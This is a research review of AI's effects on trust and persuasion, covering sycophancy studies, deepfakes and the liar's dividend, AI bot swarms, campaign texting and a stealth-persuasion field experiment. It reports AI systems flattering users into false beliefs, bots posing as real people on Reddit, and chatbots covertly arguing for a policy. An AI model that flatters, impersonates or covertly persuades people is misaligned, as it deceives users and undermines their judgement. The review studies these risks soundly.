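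The experiments had no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Real chatbots rarely condemn their users as consistently as the critical version did. The third experiment was the closest to ordinary use, and it showed the smallest effect on willingness to repair, about 10%. Some of its participants may also have been in the right.

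### Warmth

People who are kind to us usually wish us well, so we expect them to tell us the truth. That expectation is only partly reliable even among friends, since people soften bad news and tell white lies to keep the peace. A chatbot's warmth is a style of writing that a developer can add, and adding it may make the answers worse.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer, and told it to preserve their meaning and facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

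The original models got 4 to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test, and warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

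To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who relied on these tests would have seen little wrong.

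Models may sacrifice correctness for warmth because kindness and contradiction seldom go together in human writing, or because raters reward warmth over correctness. Commercial developers may have better ways to combine warmth with correctness, and users may rarely send messages that mix sadness with a false factual claim. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy. A friendly tone on its own seems to do less harm. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendlier wording of the same verdict had no detectable effect on how participants judged the conflict.

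### Repeated private conversation

A person who has listened to your troubles for months without gossiping or sneering has passed up many chances to hurt you, which is a good reason to confide in them again. A chatbot will also listen every night without complaint, but it gives up nothing by doing so. Because the conversation is private, nobody who knows you is there to object when it gives bad advice.

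*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people start to form a habit of turning to AI for support. Participants said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. Only people who had wanted an AI rated AI support higher than human support. But talking to an AI made participants more likely to choose one next time, whatever their initial preference. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

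Participants found the stranger they talked to much less judgemental than they had feared. This rating improved by 1.23 points for the human partner, compared with 0.52 points for the AI. Someone who turns to a chatbot to avoid being judged misses the chance to discover this.

For a longer test, Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI and asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when they turned personal. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without a chatbot. It also measured whom people said they would choose, and they may still have confided in their friends as often as before. Choosing the chatbot may be sensible for someone with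 nobody to talk to.

### Why experience may not correct misplaced trust

Users who have talked with an AI for a long time should at least have a track record to judge it by. In their other experiments, Jones and colleagues had psychology students discuss five questions with an AI. On the first four, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

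| Student's view of the fifth question | Learned the correct answers along the way? | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers after each conversation became warier of the bad assistant, but not wary enough. For students who didn't, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. In the last row, nearly half the students gave up a correct answer after talking to an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. Their confidence in that answer had averaged about 95%.

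The AI agreed with two of each student's first four answers and disputed the other two, and half of the student's answers were wrong. An assistant that was always wrong therefore agreed as often as one that was always right, so a student who never saw the correct answers could not tell them apart by how often they agreed. Students did notice some bad arguments. When the AI disputed their answers in the early conversations of the experiment in the last row, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. But rejecting a false answer did not make them more cautious on the fifth question.

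People also seemed to trust the AI from the start and to stop only when they saw it fail. But these figures measure agreement, which depends on the strength of the arguments as well as on trust. In the experiment with confident answers, the AI persuaded 42% of students when it could argue and 17% when it gave only its answer. The researchers had also told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts. No commercial chatbot is wrong every time, but its users could be just as slow to notice that it is weak in one subject.

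### What misplaced reliance can cost voters

People often discover mistakes about voting rules too late to fix them. A voter who learns that she missed the registration deadline, for example, can't go back and register. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned an audit of how seven chatbots answered real voters' questions before the 2026 midterm elections. In October, according to NPR, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

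Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. For Michigan's 4th congressional district, for example, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. A user who trusted every chatbot at the average rate would have trusted Claude too much and ChatGPT slightly too little.

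Anthropic objected that the auditors had collected part of their data through an API, a connection that lets other software query the model directly, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that a separate study it ran had found answers from the API and Claude's website comparable. That study was internal, so it is weaker evidence than a published one would be. The audit counted wrong answers, but nobody knows how many voters acted on them.

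### When trust is deserved and how to measure it

About 86% of the voting answers were accurate and current, and the audit did not compare them with what the same voters would have learned from a neighbour or a quick web search. People can also make mistakes by refusing good advice. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the assistant was always right, but students who disagreed with it rejected its answer 17% of the time. The paper also reviews earlier research that found people sometimes trust computers less than is rational.

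Suppose a voter would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right on her own, and a chatbot would get 90. If she always follows the chatbot, she gets 90. If distrust makes her ignore half its answers at random, she gets about 75. But if she can spot five of its ten mistakes without rejecting any correct answers, she gets 95. So she should rely heavily on a source that is more accurate than she is, but check the answers that are most likely to be wrong and those where a mistake would do the most harm. For example, she should check a registration deadline on the election office's website.

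One way to measure calibrated trust is to subtract the percentage of an adviser's wrong answers that people accept from the percentage of its correct answers that they accept. Someone who believes everything scores 0 (100 − 100), as does someone who believes nothing (0 − 0), while someone who accepts only the correct answers scores 100. By this measure, participants who faced GPT-5 on the last question scored 15 (78 − 63), while those who faced a human adviser scored 32 (65 − 33).

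Researchers can also ask people how likely each answer is to be correct, then check whether about 90% of the answers they rate 90% likely are right. Researchers should run either test separately for each topic. They should also withhold the correct answers from at least some participants until the end, because people who consult a chatbot about a quarrel or an election seldom learn immediately whether it was right.

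## How AI gives people reasons to distrust one another

A person who never uses a chatbot can still trust others less because of AI, since she knows that other people can use it. She may doubt a genuine recording, wonder whether a friend wrote his own apology, or dismiss a crowd of real people as bots. She may also come to think badly of people she has never met. Researchers have tested some of these effects in experiments, but others are still mostly predictions.

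### Doubt about evidence

A politician caught on camera taking a bribe can now say that the video is a deepfake, meaning AI-made footage of something that never happened. In *Deep Fakes*, the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They point out that this dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes. Learning about them makes people harder to fool with a fake video, but also more willing to believe a guilty person who claims that a real one is fake.

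Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect could be. Let p be the chance that the politician took the bribe, as a viewer would judge it before seeing any video. Assume that a real bribe always yields a video, and let f be the chance that an equally convincing video would appear without a bribe. The viewer can then end up watching such a video in two ways. Either he took the bribe (probability p), or he didn't and a convincing video appeared anyway (probability (1 − p)f). Her belief that he is guilty should be the first probability divided by the sum of both:

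p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table uses a starting belief of p = 0.3. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| Chance of an equally convincing video without a bribe (f) | Belief in the bribe after seeing the video |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

In the last row the video is worthless, because the viewer would have seen one either way. *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, by the philosopher Don Fallis, makes the same point by arguing that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry to their viewers. In a related calculation, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as one minus the viewer's belief in a genuine recording. By that definition, the dividend in the example grows from 2% to 41% as f rises from 0.01 to 0.3.

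A fall in belief is sometimes correct. If convincing fakes of this kind appear in 30% of cases without a bribe, 0.59 is the right level of belief. The harm comes when the true rate is 1% but the viewer has learned to assume 30%. She then gives a guilty man far more benefit of the doubt than the evidence allows, even though nobody has shown her a fake.

The value of f also depends on who shows the video. A reporter who would lose her job over a forgery is less likely to supply one than an anonymous account is. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) argues that deepfakes look much less alarming once we recognise how social norms support our trust in recordings, and that the history of doctored photographs offers precedents.

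People seem to judge the source of a recording. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared a recording in which Sudan's General al-Burhan supposedly ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators later found that it was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined 106 of the most-liked comments and found that 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. The most common reasons for distrust were the presenter's reputation and suspected motives (37%), while about 10% mentioned AI. However, popular comments are a poor sample of everyone who heard the recording. People who reject a fake because they dislike its source might also reject a genuine recording for the same reason.

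### Does crying "deepfake" work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four former politicians, two from each party, making a real offensive or embarrassing remark. In most experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. When making this claim, the politician either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or accused political opponents of a smear. The researchers invented these replies and told participants so afterwards.

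The table shows how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this kind of research.

| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video, 2021 | Scandal on video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.17 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
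| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | No detectable effect | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and got no reply from the politician said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The lie worked on the politician's own party, on independents and even on supporters of the other party. It mostly failed when people saw the scandal on video. The one exception came just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. By then, the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22% to 8%.

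The claims that worked best therefore had little to do with AI, since people could write false news stories long before AI could. Schiff and colleagues also compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that didn't mention fakes. The claim of misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but they couldn't distinguish its effect from that of the plain denial. Modern talk of fakes may add little to what liars could always gain by denying things. It may also have made plain denials more believable, but the experiment couldn't test this.

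Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it too early to conclude that video is safe from false claims that it is fake. Early in 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership at 4.4 for one clip and 4.1 for the other, while those who read the apology rated it at 3.0 for both. The claim also made people more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

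But an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation, and the study had no comparison group in which the politician stayed silent. The gap may therefore show that apologising hurts a politician more than it shows that lying helps. In the researchers' analysis, doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. More worryingly, when asked whether one of the two clips was manipulated, even people who had read the apology gave an average answer of 4.1, which is almost "undecided". The researchers had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspect one.

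A false claim of fakery can also succeed without convincing many people. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial who responds to a video of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges reject it, for instance because the prosecution first has to prove that the file is genuine. Schiff and colleagues give a political example from Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur a failed coup.

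### Suspicion of messages

A careful apology used to show at least that someone had taken the time to write it. Suppose, for illustration, that after a quarrel 80 in 100 considerate people would write one, but only 20 in 100 inconsiderate people would. Receiving one should then multiply by four the odds that the sender is considerate. If AI makes apologies so easy to write that those numbers rise to 90 and 75, the same words multiply the odds by only 1.2. This is why people can become suspicious of a sender even when the message itself is perfectly good.

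*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested this idea with imagined messages that either apologised or blamed, some of them labelled as written with AI help. Participants judged how likely each message was to come from a warm person or a cold one, and they treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. By the same logic, an AI-assisted insult should count less against its sender.

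Early experiments found that suspicion of AI use could by itself reduce trust. In 2019, Jakesch and colleagues showed people real Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants rated hosts as less trustworthy when a label said the host had used an AI writing assistant. This loss of trust appeared when readers believed that some profiles were AI-written and others were not, a pattern known as the "Replicant Effect". If that is right, the effect might shrink once people assume that everyone uses AI, although a profile would then also reveal less about its owner.

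Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) studied live conversations in which people could use replies suggested by an algorithm. Using the suggestions made people write faster and in more positive language, and their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But people rated a partner more negatively if they suspected that partner of using the suggestions.

Later work mostly confirms that disclosing AI use lowers trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that disclosure lowered trust because people saw the AI use as less legitimate, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews. Trust fell whether or not people had already suspected AI use, so admitting what a reader has guessed doesn't seem to earn much credit for honesty. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the decline was smaller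 among people who thought well of AI. It also describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when it was labelled as AI-assisted, but thought its author less qualified and less hard-working.

Some studies find no penalty, perhaps because they ask readers about the text rather than its author. In a larger experiment, Li and Yang (2024) put AI labels on both AI-written misinformation and accurate human writing, and found that the labels had no significant effect on how credible or accurate readers thought the content was. Jakesch and colleagues, by contrast, had asked about a person. The form of the disclosure may also matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) gave 40 people news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. Because the sample was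 so small, this result needs testing in a larger study.

If senders are penalised for disclosing that they used AI, but not for staying silent unless someone finds out, many will stay silent. Readers who understand this have a reason to suspect every message that doesn't disclose AI use, including those from people who don't use AI. The experiments measure single judgements, mostly of strangers or imagined senders, so they can't show how far this distrust grows among friends and colleagues, who have other grounds for trusting one another.

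### False crowds

A view looks more reasonable when more people seem to hold it, and AI accounts can make a view seem more common than it is. Suppose 200 people post on an online forum in a typical week, and four of them hold some fringe view. Readers then see the view from 2% of posters. If one operator adds 100 AI accounts that all argue for it, that share rises to 104 out of 300, or about 35%, even though no real member has changed their mind. Some members may then adopt the view because it looks normal, and others who disagree may stop posting, which would raise the percentage further.

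*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science) describes an operation that could do this. In an AI swarm, many AI-run accounts work together while posing as separate people. Each account keeps a stable identity and a memory of its past conversations. The accounts pursue a shared goal but vary their tone and content, adjust to the replies they get, and need little human supervision. Older bots were easier to catch because they posted the same text at suspiciously similar times. A swarm can also plant the same story in communities that normally disagree, so that the story seems to have support from both sides.

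Much of the paper is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say that the harms they describe may occur only under certain conditions, such as when platforms reward coordinated messaging. They expect that one operator could run thousands of personas, test millions of small variations in wording and gradually change how a community talks. The cases observed so far are more modest. Deepfakes and fabricated news outlets appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI systems will be trained on them.

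The best-measured precedent is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which staff ran fake accounts largely by hand. The campaign reached a narrow audience, with 1% of users seeing 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, which is a reason not to assume that AI campaigns will succeed. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI removes the limits on labour and speed that held such operations back, and that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout would miss.

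Swarms of AI accounts may produce distrust more reliably than they persuade. An operator can gain even when someone exposes the swarm, because people then know that any friendly stranger online might be software. Real people get accused of being bots, and opponents can use the accusation to discredit them. Schroeder and colleagues expect some users to retreat into private groups, where conversation may improve but people meet fewer who disagree with them. They also see possible benefits, including a return to accountable news outlets.

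From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion in a real community by posting AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The moderators learned of it only afterwards (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The bots made more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and some claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

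PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the study's main claim, that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. That figure deserves little weight because outsiders cannot check how the team chose its comparison. The university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning.

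The experiment also differed from a swarm in that its accounts joined individual debates without trying to fake a consensus, and people reviewed the comments before posting them. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts. That is a fair rate of detection, but the filters missed 13. The invented survivor may have harmed trust more than any of the arguments did. A member who was moved by that story and later learned that a machine wrote it has reason to doubt the next survivor, who may be real. Proof that an account belongs to a person would help, though it wouldn't stop a real person from inventing a past.

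### A distorted picture of opponents

Most people know their political opponents largely through a screen, so whoever chooses what appears there can change what they think of those opponents. The crudest method is to fabricate evidence. Chesney and Citron imagined a fake video of a police officer shooting an unarmed person, and another of a community leader calling for violence against the police. Either could start a riot in a town that was already tense. People more readily believe bad things about a group they dislike, so a fake of this kind needs less polish than one that contradicts what its viewers expect.

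Exposing a deepfake may not repair the damage. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for a politician even among viewers who suspected the clips were fake, and fact-checks did not fully undo the harm. An innocent politician thus keeps some of the blame for a fake video, which is the reverse of the liar's dividend, where a guilty politician escapes blame for a real one.

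Genuine material is often enough to make people distrust one another. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility* that deepfakes dominate the discussion, although other misleading videos, such as real footage with a false description, are more common. Choosing which real posts people see can mislead them even without a false description. If a party has a million supporters online and one in a thousand posts something vicious this month, that makes a thousand vicious posts. A reader who sees thirty of them and nothing else from that party will think its supporters are vicious, even though every post she saw was genuine. An AI system can search for such posts around the clock and match them to each reader's fears, and feeds that reward outrage spread them further. A signed record proving that each post is real would not correct the reader's impression.

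The method is older than generative AI. Chesney and Citron recall that Russian operators organised both a protest against radical Islam in Houston and the counter-protest to it. People who came could see real opponents across the street, but did not know that the same people had invited both sides. Schroeder and colleagues think that AI swarms could do something similar online by giving each community its own version of events. They think swarms could also harass politicians, journalists and academics until they withdrew from public life. If those who leave are moderates, each side will look more extreme.

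This route has the least direct evidence. The experiment that Petrova describes measured opinions of a politician, and doesn't show that fakes make people think worse of the neighbours who vote for him. Chesney and Citron's claim that deepfakes would deepen social divisions was a prediction. The Houston episode shows that somebody tried to deepen them, but not how well it worked.

### How much of the decline in trust is due to AI?

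In the United States, the best-documented fall in trust between people happened before generative AI could have caused it. The Pew Research Center (2025) reports that the share of American adults who said most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Pew's own survey in 2023 and 2024 found 34% again, with no sign of a sudden drop after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The comparison is rough because different organisations ran the two surveys, and a stable average can hide changes in particular communities.

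Trust in the news media was already low when ChatGPT was released. In the experiments of Schiff and colleagues, the last of which took place that month, only 23 to 33% of participants who saw no claim of misinformation said they trusted the media. Politicians were also already calling real evidence fake. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister spoke of "fake photos" when asked about images of police violence in Catalonia, and an American mayor dismissed recordings of his own offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Chesney and Citron blamed part of the growing distrust of news on President Trump and like-minded broadcasters. Schroeder and colleagues write that decades of technological disruption and democratic backsliding had already strained the public sphere.

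The experiments give little sign that encountering doubt once lowers trust in general. Schiff and colleagues found that trust in the media was no lower when a politician falsely claimed that a story was misinformation than when the politician stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than when the politician apologised, perhaps because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no effect even compared with an apology, but with their small sample they could easily have missed an effect of that size. People who mistook the real video for a deepfake trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust may have come first and made them more likely to think the video was fake.

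None of this rules out a slower effect. Someone who hears "it's fake" every week for five years may react differently from someone who hears it once in a survey. To measure how much AI contributes to distrust, researchers would need to follow similar communities that encountered AI-made content at different times, and ask about trust in neighbours and strangers as well as in newspapers. They would also have to separate the effects of AI from the effects of alarm about it. Grohmann and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make people doubt accurate information, so some of the distrust that people blame on fakes may come from warnings about them.

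## How much AI persuasion happens outside experiments

In the experiments where chatbots shifted opinions by ten points, participants were paid to talk to them. Vanguard notes that the election studies recruited people on online gig-work platforms. Voters at home aren't paid to reply to political messages, and most don't reply.

An AI's influence on a whole electorate depends on four numbers multiplied together:

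average shift = reach × engagement × effect per conversation × persistence

The total effect of AI persuasion on a vote is the product of reach, engagement, effect per conversation and persistence. Reach is the share of voters who receive the message, and engagement is the share of those recipients who then talk with the AI. Experiments measure the effect per conversation. Persistence is the fraction of that effect that remains on election day. A paid experiment sets reach and engagement at 100%. Outside experiments, either can be close to zero, which makes the total effect close to zero however persuasive the AI is.

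### Campaign texting

American campaigns began using AI to text voters on a large scale before the 2026 midterm elections. In the systems described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for talking to voters. The system can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what each voter cares about and, in some cases, try to change minds. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson said in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that a person nearly always writes and sends the opening text, and that the AI takes over if the voter answers.

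One firm, Vector Political, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. In July it had told KERA News that 5 to 10% of people replied, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied exchanged ten or more texts. Together, these figures imply that 0.5 to 2% of recipients had long exchanges. The 1.2% is within that range, so the firm may count only longer exchanges as conversations. Vector sells this service and has a reason to present it well, but the rate is not unusual. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that a group supporting the judicial candidate Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million "undecided" voters and got replies from over 10,000, or about 0.9%.

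Suppose that all 3 million texts had gone to different people in a state with 6 million voters. Suppose also that each conversation had a 10-point effect, as in the British experiments, and 40% of that effect remained a month later, roughly as Hackenburg and colleagues found. The table starts with everybody in the electorate talking to the AI, then applies the other numbers one at a time.

| Step | Value | Average shift across all 6 million voters |
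|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation, if everyone talked | 10 points | 10 points |
| Reach | 50% | 5 points |
| Engagement | 1.2% | 0.06 points |
| Persistence after a month | 40% | 0.02 points |

About one in 25 American participants in the election experiments changed which candidate they said they would vote for. At that rate, 35,000 conversations would change about 1,400 stated intentions, and if a third of those changes lasted a month, about 470 would remain. That could decide a very close local race but would be too few to detect in a statewide poll.

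These figures depend on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that text conversations with voters persuade as well as the experimental conversations with paid participants. The experimental chatbots did best when they wrote long messages full of claims, but Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told KERA News that the era of the long political text was over. His company guides its bots to say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. People who choose to reply may also differ from paid participants. They may be unusually curious, and so easier to persuade, or they may already support the candidate and have no opinion to change. The calculation also assumes that the other side isn't texting the same voters, and it ignores any effect on the 99% who never talk to the bot, some of whom may be reminded to vote or annoyed.

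If the 35,000 conversations were with different people, the result is the same whether the firm sent each voter one text or three, because extra texts to the same voters would lower reach and raise engagement by the same factor. To have more influence, a campaign needs more conversations, and their number depends on how many people are willing to talk.

### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

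A persuader could avoid the problem of unanswered texts by working inside a chatbot that people already use for other things. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment whose plan he had registered in advance. He assigned 3,160 participants at random to one of three conditions:

- a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so
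- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

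The most likely reason for the gap is that fewer people in the stealth condition discussed the policy. Everyone in the open condition was supposed to have a conversation about it, whereas the stealth chatbot could argue for it only if the subject came up, and most people seldom discuss it with a chatbot. If the policy came up for only one participant in ten, and those participants moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average across the group would be 0.034. The average would be the same if the policy came up for everyone and the hidden arguments hardly worked, so a small average could mean either that stealth persuasion is weak or that it is strong but rarely has an opportunity to work.

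Timing may also explain part of the difference. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect. A chatbot that persuades openly can also fit many arguments into a few minutes, while one that has to hide its purpose must keep its arguments short enough to pass as ordinary help.

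The average effect was tiny, and for anyone who fears that a company could secretly steer its users, that matters more than the reason for it. With about a thousand people in each group, chance alone could plausibly produce a difference of 0.034, but the true effect could also be two or three times larger. The experiment covered one economic policy for eight weeks, so it can't rule out larger effects over years, on subjects people raise more often, or from a chatbot that strengthens views its users already hold.

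A small effect can also matter if it reaches enough people. If the one-percentage-point estimate is right and applies elsewhere, a chatbot with 10 million voters among its users could change 100,000 answers to such a question. A texting firm that changed the minds of one in 25 people it talked to would need 2.5 million conversations to do the same.

### The 2026 American midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first American election with heavy spending on AI-generated advertising. Erika Fowler of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, told CNA that this spending rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million (*Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*). Her project found close to 300 such ads. According to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), more than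 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost.

One AI video ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told KPBS that the ads may have failed because so many were absurd, and that effective ads are often true stories told by real people. A Texan programmer who had seen some of the ads remembered thinking they were obviously fake but couldn't recall what they were about. He took the use of AI in an ad as a sign that the campaign didn't care about what it was making.

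The Republicans' defeat is weak evidence that their AI-made ads had no effect. Many polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. Measuring the effect would have required choosing at random which areas saw AI-made ads and which saw conventional ones. The ads also differed from the chatbots used in experiments. AI made them cheaper to produce, but viewers could not argue with them or ask for evidence, and political advertising has small effects even when people make it. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI ads to be indistinguishable from conventional ones by 2028, in which case their absurdity would no longer put voters on guard.

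Foreign operations had more trouble finding an audience. According to CNA, US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but the efforts appeared minimal overall. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, studied three China-linked groups of accounts on X and found that most of the attention they drew came from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running operation backed by the Russian state, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts to target American, Israeli and French elections at once. More than 1,000 automated accounts boosted the posts. These figures measure only the operation's output, and much of the apparent response came from its own bots.

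AI developers can observe some of these campaigns because the operators use the developers' products to write their material. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported on a covert campaign linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under invented bylines since July 2025. Most were about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the midterms, according to CNA. This is again a count of output, because a developer can see what users ask its model to write, but only the owner of the website where the text appears can count its readers. Threat reports from developers are therefore better evidence of what operators are trying to do than of whom they reach, and they miss operators who run open models on their own computers.

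In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an analysis of foreign influence campaigns, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of the campaigns, but says it remains in question whether they influence public opinion. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot capture. He may be right, but there is no measurement of that loss from the midterms either.

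### The sceptics' case

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but questions how much they matter. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Cost estimates support his argument. He cites one by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, who had compared a chatbot with a campaign advertisement. Once they included the price of reaching people, AI persuasion cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. AI makes the messages almost free to write, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters, so the total saving is a smaller, though still substantial, 25 to 52%.

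Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a technology that out-persuades the best humans, we should be able to see it working, and we don't. He concludes that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He writes that AIs can out-debate people but "can't make you listen". He also treats persuasion as a test case for whether AI systems that do well on easily scored tasks will also do well on messy ones such as research. He thinks persuasion is a rare messy task on which researchers can compare test results with real-world events.

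Tadepalli is right that nobody has shown a large effect. But in the texting example, even if every conversation worked as well as in the laboratory, the average shift would be 0.02 points, which no poll would detect. The quiet midterms are therefore evidence against the idea that AI can already swing elections on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how political bots affect the few people who do talk to them. Kalla's experiment, which appeared nine days after Tadepalli's essay, is better evidence for Tadepalli's view because it measured the effect directly and had a comparison group.

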